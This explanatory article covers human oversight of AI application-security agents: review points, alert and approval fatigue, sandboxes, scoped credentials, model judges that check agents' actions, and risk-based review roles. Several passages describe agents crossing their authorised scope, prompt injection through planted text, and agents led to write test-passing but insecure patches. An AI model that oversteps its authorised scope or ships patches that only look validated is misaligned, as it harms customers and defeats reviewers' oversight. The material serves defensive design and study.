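# Human Oversight of Application Security Agents: Guardrails, Review Roles and Alert Fatigue

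## What application security agents do and where people review them

Application security (AppSec) is the work of finding and removing flaws in software that an attacker could use, for instance, to read other people's records or take over a server. Developers and security teams have long automated parts of this work. An application security agent is an AI system that automates more of it by using tools over several steps to find, confirm or fix flaws. Most of these agents rely on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text and code in answer to written instructions. A model alone answers once, whereas an agent works in a loop. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as planning, acting, reading the result and adjusting the next action.

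A review of 274 papers found that the work clustered in tasks with quick feedback that anyone can check. Offensive agents mostly discover and exploit flaws, and defensive agents mostly detect and repair them. Most defensive agents still wait for a person's approval, while offensive ones run with more freedom. An AppSec agent is both offensive and defensive, since it attacks a program in order to repair it.

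Tools look for flaws in two ways. Static analysis reads the code without running it, while dynamic testing runs the program, sends it inputs and examines the results. Both methods produce findings, which are reports that a piece of software contains a security flaw. A finding that turns out not to be a real flaw is a false positive. Triage means deciding whether a finding is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. If it is real, somebody writes a patch, a code change that removes the flaw, and submits it as a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change that goes through checks and review before it is merged into the software. The person responsible for accepting it is a maintainer. In open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, maintainers are often unpaid volunteers. Deployment, or release, then puts the changed program into use.

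### An invented flaw in an invoice search page

Suppose a company sells accounting software that lets small firms search their invoices by client name. When a bookkeeper types "Patel", the program inserts that word into a database command that lists invoices that belong to the bookkeeper's firm and carry the name Patel. If someone instead types a quotation mark followed by a fragment of database language, the quotation mark ends the search term early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. The right fragment cancels the condition that the invoices belong to the user's firm, so the page lists every firm's invoices. This is a database injection, or SQL injection, after the language that most such databases use.

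An older static scanner uses rules to trace the path from the search box to the database call, finds no step that makes the text harmless, and reports the flaw's file, line and severity. An older dynamic scanner sends a stored list of hostile inputs to the running page and looks for a database error. An agent can do both and use one to guide the other. For example, it can read the code, pick the search box as a likely target and write inputs for that page.

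Developers used to confirm a suspected flaw themselves. They opened the file, worked out whether another function cleaned the text first, and perhaps tried the attack by hand. An agent can write the attack (a "proof of concept"), log in as a test firm and check whether another firm's invoices appear. MAPTA, a system in the survey by Shahriar and colleagues, uses separate agents to explore a website, exploit it and verify the exploit in an isolated environment, so that others can reproduce what it reports.

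The next step is to repair the flaw. *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports that FindBugs, a popular scanner of the time, offered ready-made "quick fixes" for only a few kinds of defect. Developers wrote the other patches themselves. The usual patch here sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the text can never act as a command. An agent can write that change and search for other pages with the same mistake.

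The two kinds of tool differ most in testing. A developer with a scanner ran the scan again, saw the warning vanish and ran the company's ordinary tests. An agent can perform patch validation, an automatic check that a patch removes the flaw and leaves the software working. It repeats the attack to check that it fails, and runs the old tests. Suppose the agent chose a cruder repair and deleted every quotation mark and apostrophe that a user types. The attack fails and all the old tests pass, but a firm with a client named O'Brien can no longer find that client's invoices, and no test searches for O'Brien. This is a silent defect, an error in finished work that the available automatic checks do not reveal.

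An agent can open a pull request for a patch, describe the change and, if the company permits it, merge the patch and start the release. Older scanners had no part in merging or releasing patches.

### Five review points

A review point is a stage where a person can stop, change or approve the agent's work. The invoice case has five.

Before the agent runs, someone has to set its scope, which is the set of systems and actions that the company has authorised it to test or change. The scope covers, for example, whether the agent may attack the live site or only a copy, and whether it may log in as a customer or send requests to the payment service that the site calls. The person setting it has to know which systems the company owns, how they connect and what harm a test could do. An attack that exposes invoices is a data breach on the live site but harmless on a copy with made-up invoices.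 Guardrails, which are technical limits or automatic checks on what an agent can do, can enforce the scope whether or not a person is watching. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a paper on agents for offensive security testing, points out that the systems under test are often private to clients and impossible to reproduce, which is one reason why testers ask a person to review each action instead of relying on a safe copy.

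People permit individual actions while the agent works. The agent pauses before running a command and asks for consent. The person needs to know what the command will do, but the prompt may not show it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, found that uninformative approval prompts played a part in 31 of 290 reports. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but consent covers whatever code the script contains. On the invoice page, the prompt might show one web request full of odd punctuation, where a few characters determine whether the request reads a table or erases it.

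The central decision in triage is whether to accept a finding. To make it, the reviewer must know whether the user's text really reaches the database, who can open the page, and what data lies behind it. The term "false positive" can cover two different cases. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed staff of security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. These analysts distinguished false alarms, which have no real security event behind them, from "benign triggers", which are correct alarms that the organisation has a reason to tolerate, such as one about an outdated program on an old system it still needs. Similarly, if the search page exists only on an internal test server, the finding is true but the company may still leave it alone, and a tool cannot tell that from the code.

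People can also decide correctly without being able to explain why. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of one SOC real alarms from their own workplace. The employees reached the right verdict in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. The sample is small, but the result is a problem for anyone who plans to check an agent's triage against human analysts' recorded reasons.

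Accepting a patch requires a different kind of knowledge. The maintainer has to understand what the code is for, what else depends on it, and whether the patch removes the cause or blocks only the attack the agent tried. An expert in database injection who has never used the page might miss the defect above, which anyone who has dealt with a client named O'Brien could catch. Passing tests don't prove that a patch is safe either. Shahriar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used deceptive problem reports to get repair agents to produce patches that passed the tests but added serious security flaws.

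The last review point is the decision to release the patch, which someone other than the maintainer often makes. That person needs to know which versions customers run, whether the company can reverse the change quickly, and whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Timing also matters because a public patch shows attackers where to find the flaw in copies that haven't been updated.

At any of these points, the agent or an automatic check may escalate a decision, which means passing it to a person instead of settling it.

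### Earlier research on warnings and automation

Three terms describe how people come to make bad decisions at these points. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to warnings after many of them, especially when most prove unimportant, as when an analyst closes the injection warning unread because the last forty were wrong. Approval fatigue is the same decline when a person gets repeated requests to permit an agent's actions. A developer with approval fatigue might click "allow" on the thirtieth probe without looking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, as when a maintainer merges the O'Brien patch because all tests pass according to its description.

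When a tool is usually wrong, people tend to develop alert fatigue and dismiss claims that are true. A more accurate agent may replace this problem with automation bias, where people accept false claims because the tool is usually right.

Most of the research behind these ideas predates LLM agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial plants and aircraft, argues that designers automated what they could and left operators the remaining tasks of watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. People are poorly suited to both tasks. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log did not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation could also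 make the hard parts of a job harder by removing the easy parts, and the skills operators needed in an emergency faded because the machine did the daily work.

Code review differs from control-room work because a pull request doesn't change while the maintainer reads it, so the half-hour limit applies more to a person watching a running agent than to one reading a patch. The argument about skill applies more directly, because a maintainer who no longer writes database code will get worse at judging it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI agents in general wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on earlier studies and adds no new measurement of reviewers.

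Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments done since Bainbridge. People checked automation less when other tasks competed for their attention. Experts and beginners both did this, and practice alone did not prevent it. Automation bias led people to miss problems when the machine gave no warning and to act on its advice when that advice was wrong. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. If this holds for software, neither a reminder to review carefully nor a second reviewer will be enough by itself.

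Research on code scanners has examined why developers distrust or ignore their warnings. All 20 developers interviewed by Johnson and colleagues thought static analysis was worthwhile, but they named false positives and the way warnings are presented among the barriers to using it. One said that sifting through the warnings was so arduous that on seeing them he thought "ehhh forget this". Sixteen of the 20 worked at one large company, so the study is better evidence of why developers complain than of how common the complaints are. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) listed further reasons why engineers ignore warnings: the tool is outside their normal workflow, the warning gives them nothing to act on, or the bug is possible in theory but never happens in practice. In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, Distefano, Fähndrich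 and colleagues weighed missed bugs against "un-actioned reports", so even a correct warning counted against a tool if nobody acted on it.

SOCs handle more alerts, and the consequences can be public. Alahmadi and colleagues open with the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore passed it to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's staff had also switched off the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically. In the researchers' survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. They also cite a contrary finding by Kokulu and colleagues that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a significant problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suspected that people meant different things by the term, and their interviewees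 did attribute most supposed false positives to benign triggers. That would explain part of the disagreement, but someone still has to investigate benign triggers.

Approval fatigue is the newest of the three terms in this setting. *ScopeJudge* links it to people's long-documented habit of clicking through security warnings, and experiments with agents have since begun to measure this fatigue.

### Three meanings of oversight

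People use "human oversight" for arrangements in which the human has quite different roles. In the most literal one, the agent proposes each step, such as a probe of a search box, and waits for a person to approve it before proposing the next. The obvious danger is that the reviewer will develop approval fatigue.

Oversight can also mean supervising and intervening. The agent proceeds without asking, and a person follows its progress and stops or redirects it if, say, it turns from the test copy to the live database. This removes most of the prompts but brings back Bainbridge's problem of monitoring a display on which little happens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic which suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often and also interrupt agents more often. The report describes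 this as a change in the form of oversight rather than a loss of it. That seems fair, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether users stopped the agent when it mattered.

People can also set a policy and audit the results later. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that agents do routine work within declared limits, and that people review it at fixed checkpoints, when an agent is uncertain, or when costs or unusual behaviour accumulate. For the accounting company, the policy might let the agent merge any patch that changes only database queries and passes validation, while a developer reads a sample of those patches every month. Under that policy, the O'Brien defect would reach customers before anyone read the patch, and the sample might never include it.

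*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding agents into six levels by what the human still approves. At L0 and L1, the human approves each suggestion or fragment of code.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person still approves |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Proposes edits across several files | Each set of changes |
| L3 | Runs commands, tests and other tools | Individual commands or risky steps, while supervising |
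| L4 | Plans, writes, tests and submits a change unattended | The finished outcome, such as a pull request |
| L5 | Starts maintenance work on its own | The governing policy, and exceptions to it |

The levels describe how people use an agent, so one product can run at L2 in the morning and L4 overnight. The important change for review comes at L4, where flaws can reach shared systems before a person has checked anything.

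Each move up this table takes decisions away from somebody, but it may not reduce the total work. In an invented example, an older scanner reports 200 findings in the accounting software, and an analyst spends ten minutes on each, about 33 hours in all. An agent tests the same 200 findings, discards 170 and opens 30 pull requests. If a maintainer can judge each patch in five minutes, the total falls to two and a half hours. If each patch takes an hour, the total is 30 hours, nearly what it was before, and the work now falls to a developer who has to understand the code. Nobody has read the 170 discarded findings, which could include the invoice flaw.

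Review work can also shift to people outside the company. If the search code came from an open-source library, agents at every firm that uses it may find the same flaw and send their reports to the same volunteer. A company that counts only its own analysts' hours would see this as saved time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents working faster than people can review, and warns that this can go unnoticed long before a specific failure gets through. Whether automation reduces the load on human reviewers, or moves it to another review point or to other people, therefore depends on how long a sound decision takes at each point and who has to make it.

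## Technical limits on what the agent can do

A guardrail saves human work when it automatically allows or blocks an action that a person would otherwise have to review, such as writing to the live database. Most descriptions of guardrails for coding and security agents come from companies that sell the agents or the platforms they run on. These companies publish few measurements, so their descriptions are better evidence of how a product is meant to work than of how well it works.

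Basic limits on agents are already common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval of individual actions, and 14 accepted written policies. The researchers judged that none of these methods combines strong protection with little effort for the user.

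### Written scope and the difference between a rule and a prompt

An agent's first limit is its written scope. For the accounting company, this might read: "Test the copy of the site, leave the live site alone, and do not contact the payment service." A general policy does not replace a scope written for each job. In *ScopeJudge*, most of the automated judges caught almost no breaches of scope when they saw only a general policy, but they caught between 60% and 94% when they could also read the user's request.

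Where the company puts the scope matters a great deal. If it goes in the prompt, the model reads it as text, alongside web pages, problem reports and code comments. An attacker may have planted instructions in that material, an attack called prompt injection. *Balancing speed and safety*, a control framework from Amazon Web Services, warns that a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data when it reads both together. The model may also misread the rule. Wang and colleagues similarly note that policies in ordinary language work only as far as the model complies with them.

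A separate program, such as the operating system or a network filter, can enforce rules from outside the model. It checks each request the model makes and refuses any that break a rule. If the filter permits connections only to the test copy, a connection to the live site fails even when the agent has wrongly concluded that the owner approved it. But someone must be able to state each rule as a precise condition, so the program can enforce "connect only to this server" but not "change nothing that customers rely on."

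AWS builds its framework on this difference, labeling each control as deterministic (the same input always gives the same result), non-deterministic (a model judges) or human. It also divides controls by when they act. Author-time controls shape the code while the agent writes it, and include a "steering document" of security rules that the agent loads at the start and a specification that a person reviews before any code exists. Build-time controls act in the pipeline, the automated steps that test and package a change. Scanners there look for exposed passwords, flaws in the code and unsafe dependencies, and a serious finding stops the change.

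AWS treats the steering document as a strong default and relies on the pipeline to block whatever the document fails to prevent. The specification for a bug fix lists behaviour that must stay the same, so a line such as "searches for names with apostrophes must still work" could have prevented the O'Brien defect. AWS wants reviewers to concentrate on the specification instead of reading code line by line. That may be quicker, but reviewers have to anticipate a client named O'Brien before the agent writes any code. AWS gives no figures on how long either kind of review takes.

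### Separate, short-lived credentials

A credential is a password, token or key that gives access to a system. An agent that uses a developer's credential can do whatever the developer can, including things unrelated to its job. The usual remedy is to give the agent its own credential, which has only the permissions the job needs (least privilege) and expires when the job ends. An agent whose token covers only the test database can't alter the live one, and a stolen token soon stops working.

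The code-hosting platforms GitHub and GitLab both limit what their agents can access. According to GitHub, its Copilot cloud agent can write only to a single branch, which is a separate line of work on the code, and only people with write access to the project can start it. GitLab's *Composite identity* describes a token that combines the agent's account with that of the person who made the request, so the agent can reach only what both accounts can access. But scheduled jobs run without a human user, so no person's permissions limit the agent's access.

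A credential can't stop an agent from using its legitimate access badly. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit the invoice search can still break it. Restricting credentials also creates administrative work, because someone must decide what access each agent needs and widen it when a job fails for lack of permission. But nobody has to judge individual requests to systems that the credential doesn't open.

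### Sandboxing and the 84 percent figure

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent's programs can access. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before most edits and commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox with two parts. File isolation keeps the agent from changing anything outside its working folder. Network isolation keeps it from contacting unapproved servers, since it might leak data to them or download malicious software from them. Anthropic says effective sandboxing needs both. With the sandbox, the agent asks for permission only when it needs something outside these limits.

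The claim that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% comes from that page, dated 20 October 2025. Anthropic repeated the figure in a later article, *How we contain Claude across products*. The original evidence is one sentence about the company's "internal usage", which omits the number of users or sessions, the period covered and how Anthropic made the comparison. Anthropic's staff may also use the tool differently than its customers do.

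Anthropic reports that the sandbox "safely" reduces prompts by 84%, but this figure measures interruptions, not harm. A developer who used to see 100 prompts would now see 16. Whether that developer is safer depends on what the agent does in the 84 cases that no longer trigger a prompt, and on whether the developer reads the other 16 more carefully than before. Anthropic reports neither. A sandboxed agent can still write a harmful patch or damage files in the folder where it is allowed to work. The figure makes it plausible that sandboxing saves a lot of work in approving individual actions, but it doesn't measure any effect on the review of the finished patch.

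Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone must configure each new capability. Sandboxes can also hide the agent from the people who are supposed to monitor it. When Anthropic put another product inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, customers' security teams found that their monitoring software couldn't track what happened inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

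GitHub limits its agent's internet access with a firewall. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so whoever reviews the patch must also judge whether the attempt was innocent. GitHub cautions that the firewall "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution".

### Gated actions and automated judges

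A company can block an action or require the agent to wait for approval. In a trial version of its controls, GitLab sorts an agent's tools into those that read, write and delete. By default, the agent can read freely but needs a person's consent to write or delete. A project can tighten its group's rules but can't loosen them. The read, write and delete categories are easy to enforce in software, but they only roughly reflect how harmful an action is. By default, the agent could read every customer's invoices without asking but would need consent to correct a spelling mistake.

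By default, GitHub doesn't run the automated jobs triggered by an agent's pull request until someone with write access has reviewed the code and approved the run. AWS recommends human approval for irreversible actions but warns against sending every change to a person, because that can cause approval fatigue.

Another way to reduce these requests is to let a second model answer most of them. *ScopeJudge*, by staff of the security firm dreadnode, tested how well this works using recordings of agents attempting 30 security tasks in which the most direct solution crossed a stated boundary. Five professional penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' permission, labelled 4,897 actions as inside or outside the scope and judged 7.7% to be outside it. Eight models then judged the same actions.

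The researchers scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of violations a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The professionals, each scored against the majority of the others, averaged 0.78. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 0.66 and cost about $6 per thousand actions. The best proprietary model scored 0.60 and cost nearly three times as much.

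*ScopeJudge* recommends two settings, one for teams that want to save money and one for teams that can't accept a missed violation. The table applies the published rates to 1,000 actions, of which 77 would be violations.

| Setting | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Total alarms | Cost of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | 67 | 10 | 66 | 133 | $3.22 |
| Fewer misses | 73 | 4 | 115 | 188 | $4.20 |

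If every alarm goes to a person, the cheaper setting replaces 1,000 approvals with 133, but about half of those alarms are false. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks that tempted agents to break the rules. If only 1% of actions were violations and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would raise about 80 alarms per 1,000 actions, and only about nine would be real. Reviewers would get fewer requests, but so many false alarms would still create the usual conditions for alert fatigue.

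The professionals' figure of 0.78 comes from labelling recordings with the full history available and no agent waiting for an answer, so it doesn't show how a tired developer would perform on the thirtieth prompt. A judge that scores 0.66 might well do better than that developer. The study ran each setting only once, did not test whether someone could deliberately mislead the judges, and did not report the cost of the professionals' time.

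A second model can also make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent writes a faulty patch in 10% of cases, and a checking model would miss a fault in 10% of cases. If the errors are unrelated, 1% of all patches are faulty and get through. If both models fail on the same cases, 10% do. Errors are likely to overlap when both models were trained on similar data. For example, if an agent wrongly treats deleting apostrophes as a sensible way to clean a search term, the checker may accept the patch for the same reason.

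AWS says that the agent that wrote the code should not review it. Because a fresh session of the same model may keep the same blind spots, AWS recommends using a different model where practical. Switching models helps less when the problem lies in what both models read. Wang and colleagues argue that misleading text may affect both the agent and the model judging it, and that neither can know about a boundary the user never wrote down. They found no deployed system that relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, although Claude Code now has an automatic mode in which a model approves some commands.

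### Patch validation at GitHub and GitLab

Once the agent has written a patch, automatic checks decide whether it is fit for a person to read. GitHub Agentic Autofix is a product built around this step. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) gives the following sequence:

1. Someone assigns one or more alerts to Copilot. The alerts may come from CodeQL, GitHub's own static analysis tool, or from another company's scanner.
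2. The agent explores the relevant files and writes a fix.
3. It reruns the analysis to see whether the alert has gone, and revises the fix if necessary.
4. It opens a draft pull request that explains the fix and lists the checks it ran.
5. A person reviews the draft, asks for changes if needed, and decides whether to merge it.

GitHub says that producing a fix usually takes two to four minutes. Marcelo Oliveira, its vice-president of product management, said in an interview with Help Net Security (*GitHub Agentic Autofix*) that the agent also runs the project's own tests to make sure that a fix works and breaks nothing. But GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* describes the service as "best-effort". The agent validates fixes with a standard set of CodeQL queries, so it can't confirm a fix for an alert that came from a customer's own queries or from the extended security set. GitHub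 also doesn't guarantee the quality of fixes for alerts from other companies' scanners. A reviewer who sees "validated" on a pull request therefore needs to know which scanner raised the original alert.

Patch validation spares people from reading patches that leave the alert in place or fail an existing test. It can't catch silent defects such as the crude repair to the invoice page, and later experiments cover patches that pass their tests but remain insecure. Validation also makes the tests more important, because they determine which patches a person sees. Somebody has to maintain them.

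GitHub groups old alerts into campaigns. Its *Security campaigns are now generally available to help address security debt* (2025) presents them as a way to prioritise and clear a backlog. With Agentic Autofix, a team can select several alerts in a campaign and get one pull request for all of them. GitHub's *Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix* (2026) announced a related tool for general code quality that accepts up to 25 findings at once. The reviewer opens one pull request instead of 25, which helps if the fixes repeat one simple change. If the fixes differ, the reviewer still has to understand 25 changes, and one bad fix can delay the other 24.

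The interviewer told Oliveira that if an agent can open 2,000 pull requests overnight, the bottleneck moves to review. He answered that campaigns group the fixes and customers set the pace. He also advised security chiefs not to turn a backlog of alerts into a backlog of pull requests. He said they should first remove duplicates and confirm old findings, then choose the ones that attackers can reach and that matter to the business. This advice is sensible, but it leaves people with a good deal of triage to do before the agent starts.

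Oliveira also claimed that customers fixed their backlogs at four times the rate of teams without AI help, and that Autofix saved developers more than 1.5 million hours of security review in 2025. He did not explain how GitHub calculated either number. The first comes from an older version that only suggested fixes, and a faster rate doesn't show how much time people spent on each patch. Neither figure shows whether the review load fell or moved to the people who merge the fixes.

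GitLab's workflow has the same basic order. GitLab (2026) says that its agent filters out likely false positives, ranks the remaining findings, writes fixes and runs them through the customer's normal pipeline. Developers then see the change, an explanation and the test results in a merge request, GitLab's name for a pull request. The main difference is that GitLab's agent can start by itself, whereas GitHub describes Autofix as starting when someone assigns an alert. According to GitLab's *Agentic SAST Vulnerability Resolution*, once a customer has switched this on, the agent considers all findings of high or critical severity after every completed scan of the main branch. It opens a merge request, which includes its confidence score, for each finding that it can fix and that the filter hasn't marked as a possible false positive.

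GitLab's agent also goes ahead if the false-positive check fails to run properly. This prevents a technical fault from hiding a serious flaw, but it sends unfiltered work to reviewers. A person can also start the agent on every eligible finding in a project, and the ordinary bulk process creates a merge request for each. GitLab's *Beta Release*, a plan for a newer version, proposes combining related findings in one merge request, partly to reduce "review fatigue".

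Most of the controls GitHub and GitLab describe here would count as build-time controls in AWS's framework, because they check code the agent has already written. AWS puts more emphasis on the earlier stage, where a specification may prevent the agent from writing a bad patch. All three companies leave at least the riskier merges to people.

### Protected branches and limits on open pull requests

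A protected branch accepts a change only when it meets certain conditions, such as passing tests and approval by another person. Companies usually protect the branch from which they release their software, which prevents an agent from putting its own code into the product. GitHub states that its agent can't approve or merge a pull request, and that the person who asked for the work can't approve it either. Without the second rule, a developer could request a change and then count as its independent reviewer.

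GitLab solves the same problem by requiring the human who made the request to appear as the author of the merge request, as explained in *Composite Identity*, a guide for programmers who work on GitLab itself. By default, GitLab bars authors from approving their own work, so they can't approve work they delegated to an agent either. Companies can weaken this protection by making exceptions. GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* describes a feature that lets chosen automated accounts bypass approval, for example to update version numbers.

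These rules ensure that another person approves the patch, but not that they understand it. They also add work by design, since a developer who delegates ten fixes needs a colleague to approve all ten. AWS would vary the depth of review with the risk, adding a second reviewer for sensitive code and perhaps approving the simplest changes automatically. It calls human review a secondary control because reviewers can miss things.

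Open-source maintainers face a different problem because their patches come from strangers. In response to what it called an ever-growing volume of pull requests, GitHub (2026) let maintainers cap how many each outside contributor can have open at once. Contributors at the cap have to close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. GitHub later let organisations set one limit for all their projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

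The cap stops one user of an agent from flooding a volunteer maintainer with patches. It limits the number of patches regardless of quality, so a good patch may have to wait behind a poor one from the same person. It also applies to each contributor separately, so 50 companies that find the same flaw can still send 50 patches. Because it covers only people without write access, it does not help a company's own developers when their colleagues' agents produce too much. Maintainers can exempt contributors they trust, but they then have another list to manage. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, the company plans to automate some exemptions, based on signs such as an earlier accepted patch, and to extend the caps to issues, which many people use to report findings.

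### Staged release, rollback and logs

The last limits apply once someone has merged the patch. In a staged release, the company gives the new version to a small share of customers and watches for problems before giving it to the rest. If 5% of the accounting firms get the crude repair, the O'Brien defect affects far fewer people, provided one of them notices and complains. AWS adds a human approval between the whole-system tests and the release, and recommends automatic monitoring afterwards. Its pipeline service can stop or reverse a stage that fails.

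Rollback, or reversing a release, works well for a broken search page but can't recover data that has already leaked. Rolling back a security patch also restores the flaw it fixed, which the patch may already have made public. Staged release has a similar drawback, since customers still waiting for the patch remain exposed. An automatic system can carry out a rollback in moments, but someone has to decide whether the fault the patch introduced is worse than the flaw it fixed.

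Logs record what the agent did. GitHub marks each change as Copilot's work, names the person who requested it as co-author, and links it to a record of the session. GitLab says it keeps a record of every action. After a failure, investigators can use these records to find out who started a task and what followed. Logs alone don't prevent failures, however, and may not reveal them. Anthropic points out that when misleading text has led an agent to misuse its access, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. Finding the problem then requires someone who knows what the agent was supposed to be doing. GitHub makes its logs available to administrators but doesn't say who should read them or how often.

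## Who reviews what: roles, legal duties and practitioners' accounts

Technical limits leave some decisions to people, and a company has to settle in advance who makes them. Otherwise a patch may go to whoever is free, even if that person knows nothing about the code.

### Four roles

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives an example of how to divide responsibility for AI agents in general. In this example, leaders set permitted uses and escalation rules, product teams build and test the agent, security teams set baseline guardrails and look for weaknesses, and users report faults. An AppSec agent needs a slightly different division because it produces code that someone else has to maintain.

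The security team sets the agent's scope and triages its findings. The engineer who owns the code accepts or rejects the patch, as the maintainer does in an open-source project. Whoever releases the software decides when customers get the patch and how many get it at once. That decision may depend on whether support staff are available that day.

An executive accepts any remaining risk. For example, if the proper repair would break a link to customers' banks, the company may want to leave the flaw in place for three months. That is a business decision, and neither the agent nor a security engineer should make it by quietly closing the finding. In Help Net Security's *Automation, AI agents or people?*, Rob Chapman of ArmorCode, which sells software for managing security findings, assigns decisions about "risk acceptance and exceptions" to people and repeatable, low-risk work to ordinary automation.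 He assigns the investigation in between to agents, such as working out whether an attacker could reach a flaw.

All this assumes that the approver is a person. Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer of the fintech company Infineo, points out in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* that agents now have accounts in the same systems as employees. In a large organisation, an unfamiliar name on an approval may belong to an agent, and an employee could delegate approvals to an agent without anyone noticing. Garcia suggests that companies may need proof that a person is present, such as a fingerprint or a physical security key.

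### Sorting decisions by risk

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its job. Garcia's simpler test is whether the company can undo the action.

Dayos, a business software company whose case IMDA describes, used similar criteria to sort its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to an agent with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to customers. The case shows that a company can run such a scheme.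 Dayos reports savings in licence fees but no error rates, so readers can't judge whether it put each type of request in the right group.

The table applies these criteria to the accounting company. It is a worked proposal, not an industry standard.

| Decision | Can the company undo it? | Reach | Sensitivity | Proposed reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a test copy with made-up data | Yes | One copy | Low | Nobody beforehand; the security team samples the logs |
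| Dismiss a finding as false | Yes, if someone looks again | Everyone the flaw would expose | Varies | Security team, which reads every dismissal that involves login or customer data and samples the rest |
| Update a minor library in an internal tool | Yes | A few employees | Low | Automatic checks, with a later audit by the tool's owner |
| Change a database query on one page | The code, but not a data leak | Every firm that uses the page | Medium to high | The engineer who owns the page |
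| Change login, permissions or encryption | The code, but not a break-in | Every customer | High | The code's owner and a security engineer |
| Test or alter the live database | Often not | Every customer | High | Security team and database owner, before the action |
| Release a patch to all customers | Partly | Every customer | Depends on the patch | The person responsible for releases |
| Leave a serious flaw unfixed | Only until someone exploits it | Everyone exposed | High | An executive, in writing and with an end date |

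For the invoice-search patch, a security engineer first repeats the attack on the test copy. The page's owner then reads the patch and ideally asks how it handles names with apostrophes. After approval, the person responsible for releases would probably release it quickly, since the flaw exposes customers' records. An executive has to act only if the company wants to delay the repair.

Suppose the agent finds that the login page allows unlimited password guesses. It writes a patch that locks an account after five wrong guesses. The patch stops the attack and passes all the tests. But anyone who knows a bookkeeper's email address can now lock that bookkeeper out by typing five wrong passwords, perhaps on the day a tax return is due. A security engineer is likely to notice this because it is a new way to attack the company's customers. The code's owner knows whether support staff can unlock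 accounts and how long that takes. They might decide to slow down repeated guesses instead of locking the account. Whoever releases the patch should avoid the tax deadline and start with a few firms.

Even if both patches are ten lines long, the login patch needs a second reviewer because a mistake could affect every customer and judging it takes two kinds of knowledge.

### A person approves every patch

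The main argument for reading every patch is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones are dangerous. The crude invoice repair was a small change to a search box, and quick triage could easily have rated it low-risk. The person who reads a patch may also be the only one who can find a silent defect before customers do.

When a company's engineers read every patch its agent writes, each change also has a named person who accepted it, and the engineers stay familiar with their own code. If the company requires employees to get a colleague's approval for their changes but accepts the agent's patches unread, it is trusting the agent more than its staff.

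The policy fails if people approve patches without reading them. Garcia says Infineo's agents can produce dozens of pull requests in a day and that people eventually approve them in batches just to get through. He suggests that perhaps 99% of what reviewers see is fine, so they get used to approving and let the bad one through. IMDA similarly considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. A small team with five patches a week could still read each one properly.

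### People review only higher-risk patches

If reviewers can read only a limited amount of code carefully, they should read the code where mistakes would do the most harm. A company can then assign two reviewers to a login change and none to a spelling correction.

This policy may not save any time. Suppose that of the 30 pull requests in the earlier example, 4 change login or permissions, 16 change queries on customer data, and 10 only update a library's version number. Each version update takes five minutes to review, and each of the others needs a careful review that takes an hour. One person can review all 30 in just under 21 hours. If people skip the version updates but the company adds a second reviewer for each login or permissions patch, the total is 24 hours. The policy moves attention to riskier code, which may be worth the roughly three extra hours.

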